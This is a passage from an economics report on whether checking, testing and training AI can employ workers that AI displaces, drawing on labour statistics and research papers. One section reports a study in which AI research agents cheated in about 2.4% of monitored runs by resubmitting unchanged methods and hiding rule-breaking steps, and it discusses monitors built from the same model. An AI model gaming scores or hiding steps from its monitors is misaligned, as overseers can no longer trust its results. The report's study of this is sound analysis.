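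BLS adjusts the figures for particular occupations when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. For 2024 to 2034, it lowered the expected share of computer programmers because of automation and raised that of software developers because more devices contain software. It made no adjustment for testers. Slides on the method from the National Academies make the plausible argument that testing could grow because code written with AI may be less secure.

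Alongside the new projections, BLS sorted occupations into four levels of AI exposure, but these don't fill the gap. BLS cautions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high rating does not forecast a fall in employment, and that the ratings don't distinguish between automation and augmentation. Some of the underlying measures also assume that AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

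The projections are still useful for comparing job gains in testing with job losses in office work. BLS expects office and administrative support occupations to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. It expects testers to gain 10,600, or about one for every 71 office jobs lost. Faster progress in AI could raise both numbers, but testing would have to add many times the projected number of jobs to make much difference to clerks.

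### AI assurance

The best count of AI assurance jobs comes from the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supply AI assurance there and employ 12,572 people. Only 84 of the firms specialise in it. Another 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified businesses and 33 adopt AI and do assurance in-house.

It is unclear whom the 12,572 includes. Specialist firms and AI developers account for 96% of them. The other 215 firms have about 500 people between them, or two or three each, so the count for diversified businesses must include only staff who work on assurance. Specialist firms and developers average about 39 people each, which could include sales and office staff. Many of these people may not test anything, because DSIT counts advice, training and help with procedures as assurance, along with technical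 tools for assessing AI.

DSIT does not say how many people the specialists employ, but it estimates that they produce £0.36 billion of the sector's £1.01 billion in value added. If output per worker is the same throughout the sector, the specialists employ about 4,500 people. The total leaves out universities, charities and other organisations that don't sell their services.

The number of specialist firms rose from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84. DSIT presents this as significant growth, and the percentage increase is large, but it amounts to 67 more firms, most of them small. The UK government's later roadmap counts 161 UK-based assurance firms and describes independent providers as a relatively small part of the market.

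Official forecasts for the sector vary widely. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its rate over the previous five years. Ten months later the roadmap forecast over £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to using AI. At today's output per worker of about £80,000, those forecasts imply roughly 81,000 and 234,000 jobs. Both job numbers are probably too high, because rising prices and automated testing will increase revenue per worker. The government also wants to promote the industry, which gives it a reason to choose optimistic assumptions.

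### Engineers who build AI systems

Most engineers who write evaluations for AI developers work alongside the people who build the models. The closest thing to a count of these engineers comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026, about 0.3% of the workforce.

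To get this number, they trained a program to recognise advertisements for AI development jobs. Experts labelled about a thousand advertisements by hand, and the researchers used the results to write rules for labelling 50,000 more. The program's labels matched people's labels about nine times out of ten in a test on 108 advertisements. They then ran it on every US advertisement that Lightcast had collected from January 2010 to February 2026. It picked out 1.6 million, including 331,445 from 2025, which was 0.8% of all advertisements from that year.

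To estimate the number of workers from job advertisements, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita made an assumption like Lin's about job titles. If, say, half the advertisements for an occupation were for AI development, they assumed half the people in it were developing AI. The method may count too many people, because employers in a growing field advertise more jobs per existing worker. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption for AI jobs.

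The definition affects the count even more. CSET's earlier method, which counted everyone in AI-related occupations, gives nearly 28 million workers when applied to the same data, more than fifty times as many. A figure for "AI jobs" therefore needs to come with a definition.

The 519,000 figure does not count evaluators separately. It probably includes people like the evaluation engineer Box wants in Warsaw, because one of the signs the researchers looked for was skill in benchmarking models, which means measuring them on standard tests. But the most common occupations in the results are data scientist and data engineer, and CSET does not estimate how many of the 519,000 mainly do evaluation. If one in twenty did, the country would have about 26,000 evaluators. That fraction is a guess, and the true one could easily be half or twice as large. Safety evaluators are a smaller group still,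 though their numbers are growing.

The rules also leave it unclear whether AI trainers are included. People without technical skills count if their work contributes directly to developing a system, which could describe someone who grades a chatbot's answers. Adding a separate count of AI trainers to the 519,000 might therefore count some people twice.

### AI trainers

AI trainers are probably the largest group of people whose main work is judging AI output. Developers hire them because computers can check whether a program runs but can't easily judge many other kinds of work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work.

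Much of that money goes through intermediaries such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires from a vast list of professions, according to Fortune (2026). *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, August 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, said that Mercor had 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $4 million a day. Both figures come from Mercor, which has an interest in looking large to its customers and investors. 凤凰网 also gives 30,000, but as the number active in a week, which may mean that fewer work on any given day.

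Mercor's payments are more informative than its headcount. If it paid $4 million every day, it would pay about $1.46 billion a year, or $48,700 for each of 30,000 people. Each would earn that amount, which is close to the US median wage of $50,980, only if the same people worked all year and shared the money equally. 凤凰网 reported that one Mercor copywriting job paid from $45 an hour. At that rate, $1.46 billion would fund about 16,000 full-time jobs, and at twice the rate it would fund 8,000. Either figure is equivalent to less than a tenth of America's software testers.

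The totals for several firms can't safely be added together, because the same person can sign up with more than one. Job advertisements don't give a headcount either. On 4 December 2026 a specialist job board found 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate, but one listing may lead to hundreds of hires or none.

In the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically advertised about four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work open to US residents. For experts in law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These are advertised rates, and the board, AITraining.jobs, makes money from interest in such jobs. The rates also don't measure how many hours anyone gets.

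### Contracts that end without warning

Katya, one of the workers in 凤凰网's report, moved into AI training almost exactly as the hopeful account of new jobs predicts. She had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing, where AI took over much of the work. A LinkedIn advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her and she agreed to a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and lists of what made an answer good, and nobody told her whose AI she was training.

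Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had ended. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project, this time grading chatbot conversations, the introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. She worked that night until she could no longer stay awake.

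Two eight-hour days at $45 an hour pay $720. If the work can end after two days, a high hourly rate is of little use to someone who needs to pay rent.

Some people's work lasts longer. The technology news site Futurism mentions Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, and Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who in 2024 lost a job he had held for more than 20 years. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, he applied for full-time jobs for months without success before turning to freelance work. These are individual cases chosen by journalists, so they can't show how long a typical project lasts.

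Mercor also monitors its contractors with time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the software confirms people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to criticise the AI, as some have done. Using AI this way defeats the customer's purpose in paying a person. It also suggests that the systems the workers are helping to improve could do some of the work.

Displaced people do get these jobs, which the evidence on telephone operators and new job titles gave little reason to expect. Other people get them too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report from a Turkish news organisation, describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this in the evenings. AI training gives the last group extra income, but someone like Katya needs it to replace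 an income, which irregular contract work does badly.

The official count of testers probably misses most AI trainers, because they are contractors and many may still give their old occupation.

### What a growth rate of 281% means

Recruiters' figures make these occupations sound much bigger. *AI trainer roles lead global hiring surge, Randstad finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Randstad Digital, part of the recruitment company Randstad, examined 35 million job advertisements and found that AI trainer was the fastest-growing AI role, with growth of 281%. The article gives neither a starting number nor a starting date for this growth, and Randstad profits when employers believe workers are scarce.

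We can learn almost nothing about the number of jobs from the percentage without the starting number. If there were 100 advertisements for AI trainers at the start, growth of 281% would bring the total to 381. If there were 10,000, it would be 38,100. BLS expects software testing to add 10,600 jobs by growing 6%. An occupation growing by 281% would need to start with about 3,800 people to add as many.

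Randstad's figures for programmers show the same problem. Advertisements for software developers who work with AI rose by 597% from 2021, while those for traditional developers rose by 28%. If, for example, there had been 1,000 advertisements for developers who work with AI in 2021 and 100,000 for traditional developers, the increase would have been 5,970 for those who work with AI and 28,000, more than four times as many, for traditional developers.

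The number of advertisements can also grow quickly while the number of people at work hardly changes, if projects end after a few weeks and firms recruit again for each new one. This is a particular risk with AI trainers.

### Do AI-testing vacancies add to testing jobs?

A new vacancy for an AI tester adds to employment only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone to test ordinary software. The best available data on this come from Mentorpiece, whose service tracks vacancies at more than 1,500 technology companies. Its index covers people who test AI features and leaves out testers who only use AI tools.

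The share of companies hiring for AI testing rose by 0.9% in June 2026, stayed level in July and rose by 1.5% in August. Over the same months, vacancies fell for senior testers and for those who write automated tests. Vacancies for manual testers rose in July, but the increase did not last. Mentorpiece concludes that AI testing is growing at the expense of traditional roles.

The data are too thin to show that AI testing vacancies are replacing traditional ones. They cover one summer, when hiring is usually slow, and Mentorpiece does not make clear whether it means percentages or percentage points. If 100 companies were hiring AI testers in May, growth of 2.4% would add two or three. If the share rose by 2.4 percentage points, about 36 more companies out of 1,500 would be hiring them. Traditional vacancies could also have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as tight budgets. Evidence of replacement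 would have to show the same companies cutting one kind of vacancy as they added the other.

Even so, the official estimates show fewer testers in 2025 than in 2024, and the forecast is lower too. If AI testing were adding large numbers of jobs to the occupation, the total should have risen. It may be adding jobs under other titles, such as engineer or product manager, which Box uses for its evaluation staff. Those jobs would help the economy as a whole, but a manual tester who lost a job would need to qualify for a different occupation to get one.

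### The prompt engineer

Job titles in this field can also come and go faster than people can train for them. Prompt engineers write and refine instructions for language models. The title spread after ChatGPT came out, when a small change in wording could greatly change the answer. In the usual account, it then faded because newer models responded better to plain requests and programmers, marketers and others learned to write prompts as part of their own jobs.

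Randstad's figures seem to contradict this. Prompt engineer was the fifth-fastest-growing AI role on its list, with growth of 174%. But a growth rate compares only the start and end of a period. Suppose there were 100 advertisements in 2021, 600 at the peak and 274 in 2026. Growth over the whole period would be 174%, even though advertisements had fallen by more than half since the peak. The title could therefore be either declining or still growing, and there is no reliable headcount to show which.

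If the usual account is right, the work of writing prompts has outlasted the job title. Someone who learned to write prompts in 2023 still has a useful skill, but employers now expect it of people they hire for other jobs. The same may happen to evaluation. Box already treats evaluation experience as a bonus, not a requirement, so it would be a poor choice as someone's only qualification.

### The counts side by side

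The figures marked "estimate" are the rough calculations above. The others are as published, and those for AI trainers come from companies with a commercial interest in the numbers.

| Role | Headcount or other measure | Date | What it includes or leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers, US | 187,600 | 2025 | All software testing; AI testers not separate | BLS |
| Software testers, US, projection | 198,200 | 2035 | Assumes technology advances at its past pace | BLS |
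| Software testers, US, previous edition | 201,700, projected to reach 221,900 | 2024 and 2034 | Same occupation; about 14,000 openings a year | O*NET OnLine |
| Software testers, US, household survey | 93,020 | 2024 | People's own descriptions of their jobs | Data USA |
| AI assurance, UK | 12,572 people in 524 firms | 2024 | Includes advice and training; leaves out non-commercial bodies | DSIT |
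| Specialist AI assurance firms, UK | 84 firms; about 4,500 people (estimate) | 2024 | Assumes equal output per worker | DSIT |
| AI developers, US | 519,000 | March 2026 | Includes an unknown number of evaluators | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| AI trainers at Mercor | 30,000 contractors; pay for about 16,000 full-time jobs at $45 an hour (estimate) | August 2026 | One company; mostly irregular work | The Star |
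| AI trainers, advertised roles | 3,988 listings | 4 December 2026 | Only listings with hourly pay; not a headcount | AITraining.jobs |
| Prompt engineers | No headcount; advertisements up 174% | June 2026 | No starting number | Lagonsin |

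## Could checking AI's work employ the people AI displaces?

There are far fewer testers, evaluators and AI trainers today than office workers whose jobs AI threatens, but current numbers can't tell us how many there will be. If people have to check whatever AI produces, the amount of checking should grow as AI does more. How much work this creates depends on how many hours people need to review each unit of output and how much more customers buy once AI lowers prices.

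### How many hours checking gives back

Esposito and Zhang built review hours into the model with which they simulated a fall and recovery in hired hours. In the model a product consists of many tasks, and a person needs one hour for each. AI can do a task instead, using some computing and a fraction of an hour, v, in which somebody reviews the result and corrects it. If firms automate a share a of the tasks, then

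labour per unit of output = 1 − (1 − v) × a

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, firms automate 60 of them, and people spend 12 minutes reviewing AI's work for each hour it replaces. People then work 52 hours, 40 on the remaining tasks and 12 on review. If review takes only three minutes per hour replaced, the total is 43 hours, of which 3 are review. To bring back 100 hours of work, output would have to grow by 92% with the longer review (100 ÷ 52 is 1.92) and by 133% with the shorter one.

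Nobody has measured these inputs, and the answer depends heavily on them, as the table shows. Esposito and Zhang assume the 0.2 for their simulations, and the 60% and the 0.05 are only illustrations.

| Share of tasks automated | Review per hour replaced | Hours left out of 100 | Review hours among them | Growth in output needed to restore 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 76 | 6 | 32% |
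| 30% | 0.05 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 52 | 12 | 92% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 43 | 3 | 133% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 28 | 18 | 257% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 590% |

Box's claim that the need for oversight "grows in parallel" with automation holds in this model, since review hours rise with the share of tasks that firms automate. But at unchanged output, checking always gives back fewer hours than automation removes. A firm uses AI for a task only if the computing and the review together cost less than paying a person to do it. If checking took as long as doing the task, firms wouldn't use AI, so v must be below 1. For the same reason, a firm won't pay its reviewers more in total than it paid the people they replaced, unless a law or a customer demands checks that nobody made before.

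Even if output did grow by 92%, most of the recovered work would be in tasks that AI doesn't do. Of the 60 hours that people lost to AI, 23 would come back as checking and 37 as more of those tasks, which would grow from 40 of the 100 hours to 77. With three minutes of review, only 7 hours would come back as checking.

Review time is also likely to shrink. Esposito and Zhang keep it at 0.2 while their AI becomes more efficient, but a system that makes fewer mistakes should need less checking, and AI developers are trying hard to reduce mistakes. If review fell from 12 minutes to three, another 9 hours of work in every 100 would disappear even if AI took over no more tasks.

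### When customers buy enough

In the simplest case, wages are the only cost, computing is free, and the firm passes its whole saving on to customers, so the price of the product above falls by 48%. Customers would then need to buy 92% more to spend as much in total as before, and hours recover only if they spend at least that much.

Most real products need a stronger response from customers than that. Suppose the computing costs as much as 10 hours of labour, and the product also has rent, materials and other costs worth 100 hours, which AI doesn't reduce. The price then falls by 19%, from 200 to 162, and customers would have to nearly double their purchases in response. The price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price, would have to be about 3.

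Demand might grow that much where people go without something because it costs too much. Many small firms want custom software but can't afford it, and Levie described Box hiring for work it could not previously justify. Such growth is much less likely where customers need a fixed amount. A company closes its books twelve times a year, however cheap bookkeeping becomes. Programming seems to fall between these cases, since output has risen in France and the United States while employment has fallen.

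Growth is easier for a single firm than for an industry. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm that cuts its price by 1% relative to its rivals sells about 4% more, largely by taking their customers. Once all the firms have the same AI, they can't all gain customers this way. An industry that expands by 5% a year also needs about 13 years to grow by 92% and about 17 to grow by 133%, which is too slow for most people who lose their jobs at the start.

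New products can make up part of the difference. Esposito and Zhang's condition for recovery counts the hours spent developing and maintaining new products as well as those spent making more of the old ones. If sales of the product in the example rose by 50%, that would restore 26 of the 48 lost hours, and new products would have to supply the other 22. In their simulations, new products account for most of the recovery in hours. When they only made AI computing more efficient, hired hours after 15 years were 0.03% below where they began. When they only made it easier to start a project, hours were 0.30% higher. Both results depend on the sizes of improvement that Esposito and Zhang chose, but they suggest that people displaced by AI should look for work on new products, with checking as one part of that work.

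### Why checking could become the scarce input

The review rule treats checking as a cost to keep down, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) see it as the limit on the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at everything), they argue that once machines can do almost any task whose result can be measured, the shortage will be of people able to tell whether the result is any good.

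For each task they compare two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × stored knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate falls quickly because computing power and stored knowledge grow quickly. Human time and experience, which checking depends on, grow more slowly. The time until mistakes show also varies enormously, since a programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the program fails to run, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as part of the cost of checking, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers that cost because an experienced person can often see where a plan will go wrong without waiting.

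Firms then decide whether AI is cheaper than a person and whether checking its work fits their budget for checking. The paper names the four situations that result.

| | The firm can afford the checking | The checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | AI does the work and people check it (Safe Industrial Zone) | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly (Runaway Risk Zone) |
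| A person is cheaper than AI | People do the work, and others can check it (Human Artisan Zone) | People do work that is hard for anyone to check (Pure Tacit Zone) |

AI creates checking jobs only in the top left, where people check its work. Catalini and colleagues expect the top right, where its work goes unchecked, to grow, because a firm that uses unchecked AI keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. In their view, a shortage of human checkers may leave a lot of AI work unchecked instead of creating jobs.

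This paper is theoretical and measures neither cost. Its conclusion depends on checking staying expensive, but Catalini and colleagues also discuss tools that would make an AI system's work easier to inspect. If such tools improve as fast as AI does, checking won't be the bottleneck, and a reviewer will get through far more work in a day.

### Lost junior training, and experts who train their replacements

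Catalini and colleagues also worry about a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the work that trains future checkers. A junior lawyer learns to spot a bad contract by drafting and correcting many ordinary ones. If AI drafts those, firms have little reason to employ juniors, and some years later they have no senior lawyers to check the AI.

In their equation, experience fades a little each year and grows through study multiplied by practice, so study without practice adds nothing. In a simplified version, the long-run stock of experience equals yearly practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If practice halves, the profession eventually has half the experience, and by the formula each check costs twice as much if wages stay the same.

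Catalini and colleagues point out that the fall in employment of young Americans in exposed occupations is consistent with this. The telephone companies' behaviour in the 1920s and 1930s is also consistent with it, since they kept experienced operators for the complicated calls and largely stopped hiring beginners. But this is evidence about hiring, and a loss of expertise would take years to appear. Nobody has shown such a loss yet.

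As a remedy, the paper proposes that trainees practise on simulated cases, as pilots do. But trainees would have to pay for practice that juniors used to be paid for, and the paper acknowledges that a perfect simulation of a task would also give AI everything it needs to learn the task.

The effect on displaced workers depends on their age. A 50-year-old accountant already has the experience that firms no longer give juniors, so a lack of juniors makes that accountant more valuable as a checker, at least for a while. People starting out lose the chance to learn the way the accountant did.

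The other problem, the "Codifier's Curse", affects experts. When an expert corrects an AI system's answer, the next version can learn from the correction. In Catalini and colleagues' model, stored knowledge grows in proportion to the hours experts spend checking, and more stored knowledge makes their tasks cheaper to automate. An expert who saw this coming could refuse to do the checking, but someone else with similar knowledge would probably take the money, so refusing would protect nobody. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and all of them end up worse off.

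AI trainers are the clearest case, since developers pay them to produce exactly these examples. How much this should worry someone again depends on their age. Someone five years from retirement may reasonably sell their expertise while people will still pay for it, but a 30-year-old who trains for years to do the same work is counting on a wage that the work helps to lower.

### Many jobs or a few well-paid ones?

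Scarcity raises pay, but it doesn't imply many jobs: surgeons are scarce and well paid, yet few people are surgeons. Catalini and colleagues' own reasoning suggests that only a small group will check AI's work, partly because of how they expect experts' pay to behave.

They assume that pay rises faster than experience. For example, if an expert with four times the experience checks a piece of work in a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much. Firms therefore use better checkers only where a mistake would be very expensive, as in medicine, finance or defence. Elsewhere, firms check a sample, run automatic tests or don't check at all.

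Catalini and colleagues also expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few large firms. A company that guarantees AI output needs enough capital to pay out when the output is wrong, and enough skill to know when that is likely. Few companies have both, so they predict that only a handful will sell guaranteed work, while the rest sell AI output on a best-efforts basis. They describe the people who remain as "a shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans".

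Jobs checking AI's work exist mainly where a machine can't do the checking, a person can do it at a reasonable price, and somebody cares enough about mistakes to pay. A computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct without anyone understanding how the AI found it, so that kind of checking needs hardly any people. Work that is very hard to verify, such as corporate strategy, is often too expensive to check at all. Reading contracts and reviewing medical notes probably meet all three conditions today. Work of this kind could employ a lot of checkers if AI spreads quickly through it, but there will be less of it for people to check as AI gets better at checking.

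The theory does allow for many checking jobs if governments make firms pay for the harm that unchecked AI does. Firms would then spend more on checking, and tasks would move from the top right of the table to the top left. The number of checkers would depend on law at least as much as on technology.

### The Bay Area estimate

Gupta and Kumar, who also imagined the reviewer watching over fifty bookkeeping systems, made one of the few attempts to estimate both job losses and new jobs. They scored 236 occupations by how far AI agents could take over the whole job, and projected that 91 in administration, finance and law would pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2027. Those 91 occupations employ about 580,000 people there. The table gives their three scenarios for the three years after an occupation passes the threshold.

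| Share of the 580,000 who lose their roles | Displaced | New roles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58,000 | 29,000–46,000 |
| 20% | 116,000 | 58,000–93,000 |
| 30% | 174,000 | 87,000–139,000 |

Gupta and Kumar assumed the shares in the left-hand column, saying there is no precedent from which to estimate them. They calculated the number of new roles by multiplying the number of displaced workers by 50% to 80%. That replacement ratio is also an assumption, which they describe as consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, not as a figure reported there. Because the new roles are a fixed fraction of the losses, the calculation adds at least half a new job for every displaced worker and could not have shown AI destroying jobs without creating any.

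Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry accounts give some support to the range, since new tasks offset about half of the displacement after 1987 and nearly all of it before. But those figures cover new tasks of every kind across the whole economy over decades, so they don't indicate that half of the displaced office workers in one region will find AI-related jobs within a few years.

Gupta and Kumar's bookkeeping example also fits poorly with their Bay Area estimate. The example has one reviewer for every fifty bookkeepers replaced, a ratio of 2%, while the estimate requires at least 50%. If the example is typical, nearly all of the new roles would have to come from work other than checking.

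Their list of 17 new roles partly supports this. Five are in operations and oversight, such as "AI Quality Reviewer" and "Agentic System Monitor". Another five are existing professions with AI added, such as "Senior AI-Augmented Paralegal". A paralegal who gets that title has kept a job, which is valuable but doesn't create a job for anyone else. In early 2026 the job site Indeed listed about 1,500 AI reviewer posts and 1,460 AI workflow designer posts across the United States. The low estimate for the Bay Area alone is about ten times their combined total, though listings at one moment understate a year's hiring.

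How many workers AI will displace is also uncertain. Gupta and Kumar compared their scores with employment changes between 2023 and 2024 for 296 combinations of occupation and region, and found almost no correlation (−0.04). They think AI agents had not yet spread widely enough for an effect to appear. In 2025, employment fell slightly in the finance, legal and business support industries and grew in healthcare, which is consistent with their scores. But healthcare was the only low-risk industry in the comparison, and it may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

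Most of the 17 roles that Gupta and Kumar describe require subject knowledge rather than programming. Workers need to know the subject well enough to notice a contract clause that the AI invented, or a financial model with circular assumptions. Gupta and Kumar conclude that retraining a paralegal as a software engineer is a mistake, and that it makes more sense to teach the paralegal to direct and check AI in legal work. This agrees with evidence that earlier displaced workers lost most when their new jobs made little use of their old skills.

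### When AI does the checking

All of these estimates assume that a person does the reviewing. In August 2026, a group working largely at Anthropic tested how much AI can do by itself in research on making AI behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user, and giving in to requests designed to get round safety rules.

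For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several standard tests, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test entirely hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's performance on the hidden test.

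The researchers also gave 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, up to eight hours each to contribute ideas. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better than the human ideas on all seven, after an average of just over six hours of work. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

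The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Anthropic adds that the tests are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Still, people cost nearly forty times as much per hour, so the agents could be much worse and still get the work.

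AI did much of the reviewing too. Before an agent could run its code, another AI system checked it for broken rules, such as training on the test questions. A further reviewer compared the code with the agent's written description of it. The agents had an incentive to cheat because they were trying to raise a score. Monitoring of 1,601 runs found cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. The system that approved the code was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might accept a trick for the same reason an agent did.

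People chose the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues propose keeping this division of labour, with people deciding what to measure, agents searching for methods, and people refining the best ones. That would provide work for a few experienced researchers but offer little to displaced office workers.

### Judging work that no test can score

The agents succeeded at work that a program could score. Much checking instead requires judging whether a plan is sensible or an argument holds up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can do that. They had an AI model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. Then they showed AI models pairs of proposals and asked which was better.

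The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. Guessing would average 50%, but with so few pairs it could easily score from 40% to 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at general tasks, scored close to chance.

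Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. In the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question, possibly because models then give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

People do not find such judgements easy. When the researchers first rated the proposals separately, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped the ratings in which the researchers were less than strongly confident. It reached 77% only for pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. The test therefore covers the easier cases, and even those took several experts and a discussion to settle. A firm that wants reliable human judgement on hard questions may have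 to pay more than one reviewer. That would increase the hours of review work, but only for people with expertise in the subject.

Developers use AI graders widely despite their faults, because people are slow and expensive. Some of the tests in Chen and colleagues' study relied on a language model to mark written answers. Zheng and colleagues described the best-known faults in 2023, in work cited by *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI-generated visual design. They compared AI graders with human ones on chatbot conversations and examined biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and the grader's own output. A developer can counter the position bias by running the grader twice with the answers swapped. Bias towards the grader's own kind of writing is harder to remove, and matters more when one model checks another from the same company. These findings are three years old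 and today's graders are probably better, but the TASTE results give no reason to trust them alone on questions of judgement.

### Reasons to keep people in the job

If an AI checker makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks, a human reviewer can be worth having even if they are worse at checking overall. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 10 documents out of 100. An AI checker that misses one error in ten would let one bad document through, but if it shares the system's blind spots, it might miss eight in ten and let eight through. A human reviewer who misses three in ten, for unrelated reasons, would let three through. Catalini and colleagues include this problem in their model as a penalty whenever AI checks AI, and warn that such checking produces false confidence because every document is recorded as checked.

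The size of that penalty is an assumption in the paper, and firms can reduce the penalty by using a checker from a different developer, using an ordinary program where one will do, or planting known errors to see which ones the checker finds. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so some of their errors will still overlap. But a person who looks only at the cases on which two AI checkers disagree reviews far fewer documents than one who reads them all. Shared errors therefore justify some human review, but not 12 minutes in every hour.

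Legal responsibility is a stronger reason, because better AI doesn't remove it. When a bridge fails or a patient gets the wrong drug, someone has to answer for it. Catalini and colleagues expect engineers and doctors to earn their pay increasingly by taking responsibility for work that machines have done. The effect on jobs depends on what the law requires. If it only requires a signature, one engineer can sign for a great deal of work. If it requires a person to examine each case, review hours can fall only so far. In the example with 60% of tasks automated, a rule that held review at 12 minutes when the AI's work needed only three would preserve 9 hours in every 100. The rule would also make the product more expensive, so customers would buy less of it and some of those 9 hours would be lost.

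Independence matters where a firm has an interest in passing its own product. The British government gives it as one reason to pay an outside company for AI assurance. But an outside auditor can also use AI, so the need for independence requires a separate firm with its own judgement but does little to determine how many people that firm employs.

### How long people will be better at checking

Training to check AI's work makes sense only if people will be better at it than AI for long enough to make the training worthwhile. How long that lasts probably depends on the kind of checking. AI already does much of the work where a program can score the result, and Chen and colleagues think it may soon be practical to automate safety research on faults as well understood as the ten they chose. Experienced people are still better at checking that takes judgement, though perhaps not for long.

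In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. It published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events.

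Whether a course is worth taking depends on when AI can check that kind of work well enough for employers to stop paying people to do it. That point has already come for much of the code in Chen and colleagues' study, but it could be a long way off where the law requires a human. A worker who starts two years of unpaid training in January 2027, and needs six years of higher pay to make up the lost wages, breaks even at the end of 2034. If AI took over the same checking at the end of 2030, the worker would have earned $30,000 in extra pay against $90,000 in lost wages. An accountant or nurse who can learn to check AI output in their own field within a few weeks risks very little, even if the work lasts only a year or two.

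## How does a shortage of qualified workers arise and close?

Retraining pays best when the new skill is still scarce at the end of the course. How long it stays scarce depends on how quickly employers raise pay and how quickly training expands in response. Economists have studied this most closely for American engineers. Companies and officials have warned of a shortage of engineers since the late 1950s, when the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite made Americans fear they were losing their technological lead.

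### Why economists distrust the word "shortage"

Any shortage disappears at a high enough wage. Some employers stop looking because workers would cost more than they bring in, and some people change jobs for the higher pay. In November 2025 Jim Farley, the president of Ford, said the company's dealerships had 5,000 openings for mechanics. Lemieux (2026), in *There Is No Labor Shortage*, asks why the dealers don't offer higher wages. Presumably their customers wouldn't pay the higher repair bills, in which case the dealers don't want 5,000 more mechanics at the wage it would take to get them. Lemieux concludes that a true shortage requires something that stops wages from rising, such as a legal cap.

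Similar complaints date back at least to the Second World War, when households whose servants had become too expensive spoke of a "servant shortage". Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, a RAND Corporation study, suspected that many firms were complaining of a shortage of engineers for the same reason. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, they say they lack specific evidence but have the impression that the firms complaining most were those whose own demand had grown more slowly than their competitors'.

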